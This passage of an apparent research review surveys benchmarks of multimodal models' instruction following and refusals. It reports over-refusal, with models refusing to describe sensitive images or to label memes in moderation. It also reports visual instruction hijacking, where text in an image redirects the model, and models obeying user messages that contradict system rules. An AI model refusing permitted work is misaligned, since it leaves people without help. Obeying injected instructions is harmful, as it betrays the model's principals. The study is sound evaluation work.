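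The versions with images processed them in different ways. Some had a separate encoder, either trained beforehand or starting from random weights, and one had no encoder. Another had extra modules for image tokens in the first eight layers of the language model. In simplified form, each of those layers computes

$$h_i'=h_i+F(h_i)+m_i\,\Delta F(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, $F$ is the part that all tokens use, and $\Delta F$ is the part reserved for images. The value of $m_i$ is 1 for an image token and 0 for a text token, so the extra module disappears from the calculation when the input is only text. This does not guarantee that the model behaves as before on text, because training also changes $F$.

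Every version trained with images scored within a point of the text-only version on the average of 12 language benchmarks, covering common sense, science, general knowledge and reading comprehension. This is better evidence of the effect of adding images than a comparison of released models, because all versions had the same starting model, text data and amount of further training. Together with the results of Wu and colleagues, it suggests that training on images need not harm a small model's general knowledge and reasoning if ordinary text remains a large part of the training data.

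However, the text scores may not reflect visual instruction tuning, the stage that caused most concern in earlier experiments. Brown and colleagues tuned the models on Cambrian-7M, a collection of visual instructions, before testing them on images, but they describe this step only for the visual tests. If they measured text ability before this tuning, the scores would not show any loss from learning to give short answers about images.

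When Brown and colleagues trained models from scratch but withheld images for the first 25 to 75% of training, the models did clearly worse on visual questions than models that saw images from the start, even though both saw the same total number of images. If this holds at larger scales, developers who want the best visual performance will have less reason to start from a finished instruct model, regardless of how doing so affects refusals.

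### Where Qwen3-VL's refusals might come from

NaViL and the two controlled studies from 2026 measured loss and accuracy, so they cover task performance but not instruction following or refusal. Most of the text benchmarks used by Wu and colleagues also put solved examples in the prompt, so a model could keep its score and still ignore an instruction such as a word limit. The best evidence here on instruction following after joint training is Qwen3-VL's near parity on IFEval and MultiIF, which comes from the developer's own tests of a finished model.

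The origin of refusal is harder to trace. None of the tests the Qwen team groups under alignment measures refusal, on either text or images. The team discarded tuning examples that could lead to harmful content, but it doesn't mention any set of harmful requests paired with refusals in its account of post-training. Yet in the study of safety neurons by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B refused nearly all the harmful requests, with or without a blank image.

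The model could have inherited its refusals from an instruct backbone, or learned them from examples in the pretraining text, the teacher model's replies or safety data that the team did not describe. Replacing the backbone with a base model might remove the refusals if they came from the backbone, but might make no difference if they came from the final tuning.

An experiment at the scale Brown and colleagues used could distinguish these cases. Researchers would take the base and instruct versions of one small model, train both further on the same text and images, and then give them the same final tuning. They would measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and IFEval before and after the training on text and images, and again after the final tuning. They would run the two refusal tests with and without a blank image. Repeating the final tuning without its safety examples would show how much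 of the instruct backbone's original refusal behaviour remained.

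## Tests of finished multimodal models on visual tasks

Tests of finished models measure the behaviour that users get. They can show which problems from the controlled experiments still occur in released models, and they help developers choose a model for a particular job. However, they cannot isolate the backbone's contribution, because released models also differ in their image encoders, training data, safety tuning and system prompts.

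### Several demands in one prompt

Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 prompts about images for *MIA-Bench*, usually combining several demands in each prompt. In one, the model has to imagine that it is the dog in the picture and list two objects it can see without moving its head, using bullet points and no more than 20 words. The demands fall into eight types: describing part of the image, keeping to a length, mentioning or leaving out certain things, writing in a given genre, obeying a rule of grammar, solving a maths problem, taking the viewpoint of someone in the picture, and reading text.

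GPT-4o grades each reply out of ten, with a fixed number of points for each demand. In the dog example, the viewpoint is worth four points and the other demands two each. GPT-4o's own reply lost two points because it listed a car that the dog could not have seen. A description is usually worth the most points, so a model can ignore a word limit and still score well.

GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, at 88.6%, and LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 62.2%. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, but it also scored higher than Claude 3 Opus when Claude 3 Opus was the judge. Small open models have since caught up with most of the 2024 leaders. Qwen3-VL 8B now scores 84.9%, about the same as Claude 3 Opus did in 2024, so the test is now less useful for distinguishing between good models.

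Scores in the LLaVA-NeXT family rose from 62.3% at 7 billion parameters to 79.8% at 110 billion. Qian and colleagues attribute the rise to the size of the language model, but the larger versions also use backbones from other developers, so size is only one possible cause.

Training LLaVA-NeXT 13B on 5,000 prompts of this kind raised its score from 69.2% to 78.9% but lowered its scores on most other benchmarks by one or two points. When the researchers added LLaVA-Instruct-150K to the training data, the score for keeping to a specified length fell from 86.8% to 74.7%. This agrees with Shiono and colleagues' earlier finding that the dataset makes models wordy. The total score stayed at 78.9% even though the scores for genre and for mentioning required things also fell, which is hard to explain.

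### Checking the constraints with programs

*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) checks replies with short programs instead of a model judge, as IFEval does for text. The test has 1,279 prompts in Chinese and English, with an average of three constraints each. The 52 types of constraint fall into eight categories and include a set number of paragraphs, a required keyword and the use of title case. Some types exist in only one language, and the programs count words in English but characters in Chinese. A reply's score is the share of its constraints that it meets, and the model's score is the average over all replies.

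One category is visual instruction hijacking, in which the image shows a written task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, but the user asks only for a transcription of the text. A reply passes if the number of character changes needed to turn it into the text in the image is less than 10% of the length. Qwen3-VL 8B replied "Negative" to one of these prompts, carrying out the task in the image instead of the user's request.

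| Model | Without hijacking prompts | All prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 70.5% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 74.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on similar prompts | 91.2% | 89.3% |

MiniCPM-V did better on the hijacking prompts than on the rest, while MiMo-VL and InternVL3.5 did much worse. The last row shows the effect of reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples that the researchers built in much the same way as the test, so a large gain is unsurprising. The trained model also improved on text-only IFEval, from 83.9% to 86.7%, which is better evidence of a general effect.

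Xiao and colleagues also expected better instruction following to recover some of the points that models lose on ordinary visual benchmarks for giving correct answers in the wrong format. But Qwen3-VL's average over nine general benchmarks rose only from 66.8% to 67.2%, and InternVL3.5's fell slightly, so format errors had probably lowered both models' scores only slightly on those tests.

### Whether the model needs the picture

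A model can satisfy many of these constraints without looking at the image. For example, if a prompt asks for three sentences about a street scene, a model that never received the photograph can invent a scene and still pass. He, Ju and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* that earlier multimodal tests often measure how well the language backbone follows instructions.

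Their own test, VC-IFEval, has 300 prompts with constraints that depend on the picture, such as describing only the pedestrians, comparing two objects, or counting. The model answers once with the image and once without it. GPT-4o then judges whether the first reply meets the constraints and whether it meets them better than the second one. The score is

$$S=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{CFA}_i+\text{IIS}_i),$$

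where $\text{CFA}_i$ measures whether the reply to prompt $i$ meets the constraints, and $\text{IIS}_i$ whether the image improved it. If GPT-4o thought that a model met every constraint but gained nothing from the images, the model would score 50%.

LLaVA-NeXT 8B scored 50.1% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 57.3%. The combined score does not show whether a model broke the constraints or neglected the image. In a check on related data, GPT-4o's judgements agreed with human ones about 90% of the time.

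Training results suggest that following textual constraints and following visual ones are partly separate skills. Training by Xiao and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL's score on the textual constraints in an older test, MM-IFEval, from 61.3% to 65.0%, but its score on the visual ones only from 51% to 52%. InternVL3.5 gained four points on the textual constraints and lost one on the visual ones. Preference training by He and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, raising Qwen2.5-VL's score by 8.8 points on VC-IFEval but only 0.7 on IFEval. However, VC-IFEval closely resembles their training data.

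If the backbone alone determined the textual scores, they should match the pattern of the backbone's scores on text. Qian and colleagues found that rankings on MIA-Bench and IFEval did not consistently agree. Visual training may have changed how well the models follow instructions, but the two tests also use different constraints and scoring methods.

### Following the rule and getting the answer right

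A reply can obey its instructions and still be wrong, as in the earlier example of the red bus. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, therefore score each reply for accuracy $p_i$ and for compliance $c_i$, each from 0 to 1, and combine the two:

$$\text{JSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge 0.8]\,p_i.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge 0.8]$ is 1 if compliance is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer scores 0 if it breaks the rule. The rules are in the system message. Half of the 4,516 test cases also include a user message that contradicts the rule, and the model is supposed to ignore that message.

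| Model | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy with a rule | Rule followed | Rule followed when the user contradicts it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 48.4% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.1% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 78.1% | 46.2% | 60.9% | 8.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.6% | 10.6% | 19.1% | 14.2% |

Adding a rule lowered every model's accuracy by a third or more. Yeo and Kim wrote new reference answers for the prompts with rules, so stricter marking could explain some of the drop. When the two instructions conflicted, Qwen3-VL 32B usually obeyed the wrong one, the user's. It did so more often than the smaller Qwen3-VL models, so a model that follows instructions better can also obey the wrong one more often.

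Rules that depend on the image were generally the hardest. In cases without a conflict, Claude Opus 4.7 had a combined score of 37.8% on these rules and 42.9% overall. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.4, which scored 40.0% on these rules and 40.9% overall.

### Describing a sensitive picture

When a request is plainly allowed and only the picture is sensitive, over-refusal differs from the text cases in XSTest. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) always uses the prompt "Describe the image." Each image contains text, either a harmful instruction or a harmless one with similar wording. The benchmark has 1,200 such pairs in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm.

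The refusal rate is the share of replies that a model judge labels as a direct or indirect refusal. The safe completion rate is the share of replies that describe the harmful image and warn about its content, which the researchers consider the ideal response. The table gives each model family's rates for images with harmful text, as simple averages across its models.

| Family | Models | Refusal rate | Safe completion rate |
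|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 64.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | 4 | 38.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen | 4 | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Mistral and Pixtral | 2 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The refusal and safe completion rates overlap because the judge can count a warning as an indirect refusal. The human reference answers score 100% on both. Ren and colleagues therefore estimate over-refusal by subtracting the safe completion rate from the refusal rate. The difference is about 1.5% for the GPT-5 family and 64% for GPT-4.1, so most of GPT-5's apparent refusals were safe completions.

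The remaining replies, over 90% in the GPT-5 family, described the picture without the required warning. It is debatable whether this is a failure, since someone who asks what text a picture contains may already know that the text is harmful, and transcribing it adds no information. A low safe completion rate is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than a high refusal rate.

Almost no model refused the harmless images. The main exception was Llama 4 Scout, which refused 12.7% of them, largely because it confused the instruction in the picture with the user's request. Similar confusion could explain some refusals of harmful images too. A model might correctly recognize that an instruction is harmful but wrongly attribute it to the user. The hijacking prompts also put an instruction inside an image, and several models carried it out.

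To test stability, the researchers changed the images in five ways that preserved their meaning: a photographic background, a noisy background, rotation, smaller type and translation. Most changes raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points. For example, noise raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%. Refusal rates in the GPT-5 and Gemini families usually moved by less than 5 points, but translation had a larger effect on some models. GPT-5 Nano answered 86% of the original harmful images directly, but only 62% after translation into Chinese.

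Ren and colleagues conclude that models that refuse more are less stable. This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because a refusal rate near zero cannot fall much, while one near 70% can move far in either direction.

All the images in DUAL-Bench are of text, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to photographs or to newer models. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL refused 35% to 51% of questions about a person in an image, depending on the person's demographic group, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% to 65%. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. Four other models, including GPT-4o mini, refused at most 2.2%.

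### When the picture does not contain the answer

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* tests whether models decline to answer, as they should, when an image doesn't contain the answer. Its 900 questions include some with false premises, some that need outside context, some that are vague, and some that are subjective or philosophical. A model judge sorts the replies into attempted answers, refusals that cite missing evidence, refusals that cite harm, and refusals without a clear reason.

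The researchers gave three models the same questions with different instructions. The table shows the share of questions the models refused when the instruction came before the question.

| Model | No instruction | Refuse if evidence is lacking | Refuse if harmful | Refuse if it should not be answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 27.1% | 55.3% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 32.9% | 57.4% |
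| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 56.2% |

Without an instruction, all three models attempted to answer most of the questions. About two thirds of their refusals cited missing evidence, and the rest gave no clear reason. None cited harm, so the models were not confusing a lack of evidence with danger.

The instruction about harm nearly doubled the 2B model's refusal rate, even though the questions were harmless. Only 1.3% of all that model's replies cited harm, and most of the added refusals cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. A model's stated reason can therefore differ from what caused it to refuse, so counting stated reasons only partly distinguishes refusals due to lack of knowledge from refusals on grounds of harm.

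Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it also changed how often the models refused. Refusals fell by about 8 points in both InternVL models and rose by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL. The InternVL models switched between answering and refusing on 14 to 18% of the questions, which is more than the net change of 8 points because replies switched in both directions.

Post-training had a stronger effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused 88 to 95% of the questions without any added instruction. The effect of DPO, the preference method described earlier, depended on the starting model. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 34.7% to 88.7%, but InternVL3 8B's only from 26.6% to 31.1%.

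A high refusal rate after training can include poor replies. In one condition, 31% of the fine-tuned 2B model's replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. The main effects of training remained when these replies were excluded, but a user who is told that the image doesn't show enough to answer a question and then gets an answer anyway may not know which to believe.

Every question in the test is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score. To check for this, the researchers asked each trained model to explain what was in 176 images, and none refused. Accuracy on MMMU also stayed within about two points of its earlier level. These results rule out blanket refusal, but the models might still refuse answerable questions about small or partly hidden details, which are much harder than describing an image. Gupta and Chakraborty found that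 Qwen3-VL, when told to be cautious, declined many VQAv2 questions that it could answer.

### Refusals in image moderation

In moderation, a refusal can be an error even when the picture is offensive. A platform that asks a model whether a meme is hateful needs a label, and "I can't help with that" leaves the post unclassified. If a model answers a share $q$ of the items and gets a share $a$ of those right, its accuracy over all items is

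$$A=qa.$$

The following numbers are invented. A platform has 1,000 memes, of which 400 are hateful and 600 harmless. Model A often refuses, especially when a meme is hateful, while Model B almost always answers.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful memes: correct / wrong / refused | 162 / 18 / 220 | 308 / 77 / 15 |
| Harmless memes: correct / wrong / refused | 468 / 52 / 80 | 476 / 119 / 5 |
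| Accuracy on answered memes | 630 of 700 (90.0%) | 784 of 980 (80.0%) |
| Accuracy on all memes, refusals as errors | 63.0% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy if refusals count as "hateful" | 85.0% | 79.9% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B when it answers, but it labels 154 fewer memes correctly. At its present accuracy, Model A would have to answer about 87% of the memes, instead of 70%, to label as many correctly as Model B.

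The ranking reverses again in the last row. If the platform treats every refusal as a "hateful" label, Model A correctly flags the 220 hateful memes it refused but also blocks 80 harmless ones. If the platform sends refusals to human moderators instead, they have to review 300 cases from Model A and only 20 from Model B. The better choice depends on how the platform handles refusals, so it can't be determined from accuracy on the answered memes alone.

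Vision-language models have trouble detecting hateful memes even apart from refusals. *Hateful Memes*, a common test set, includes hateful memes paired with versions made harmless by changing only the picture or only the caption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four vision-language models and found that GPT-4o mini detected hateful memes best, but its F1 scores were only 0.59 and 0.62 under two ways of prompting. One open model found about a third of the hateful memes. A low detection rate can come from wrong labels or from replies with no label, so papers should report the refusal rate with it.

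Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, count refusals separately and find that GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 memes (30%), including some harmless ones in common formats. In *VISTA*, the same model refused at most 1.6% of questions about people, so the refusal rate on one visual task does not reliably predict the rate on another.

The researchers attribute the refusals to separate filters for images and text, but their evidence is weak. They resubmitted each refused picture with a neutral request and no caption. GPT-4o mini refused half of the pictures again, and the researchers blamed the captions for the original refusals of the other half. But the combination of picture and caption could also have caused those refusals, and the second request differed from the first.

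The accuracy that Selvanayagam and Kurti report also depends on how refusals are counted. Their table of results is labelled as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to all 487 memes, not the 343 that the model answered. It shows 371 correct labels, or 76%. They coded refusals as "hateful", and if the table includes all 144 under that label, the model itself gave between 258 and 331 correct labels. Counting refusals as errors would then put its accuracy between 53% and 68%.

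The study tested one finished model, so it cannot show whether a base or an instruction-tuned backbone leads to fewer refusals in moderation. To compare them, researchers would need to report correct labels, wrong labels and refusals separately for hateful and harmless memes, as in the invented example. A single accuracy figure could make the backbone that refuses more look better or worse, depending on how they counted its refusals.
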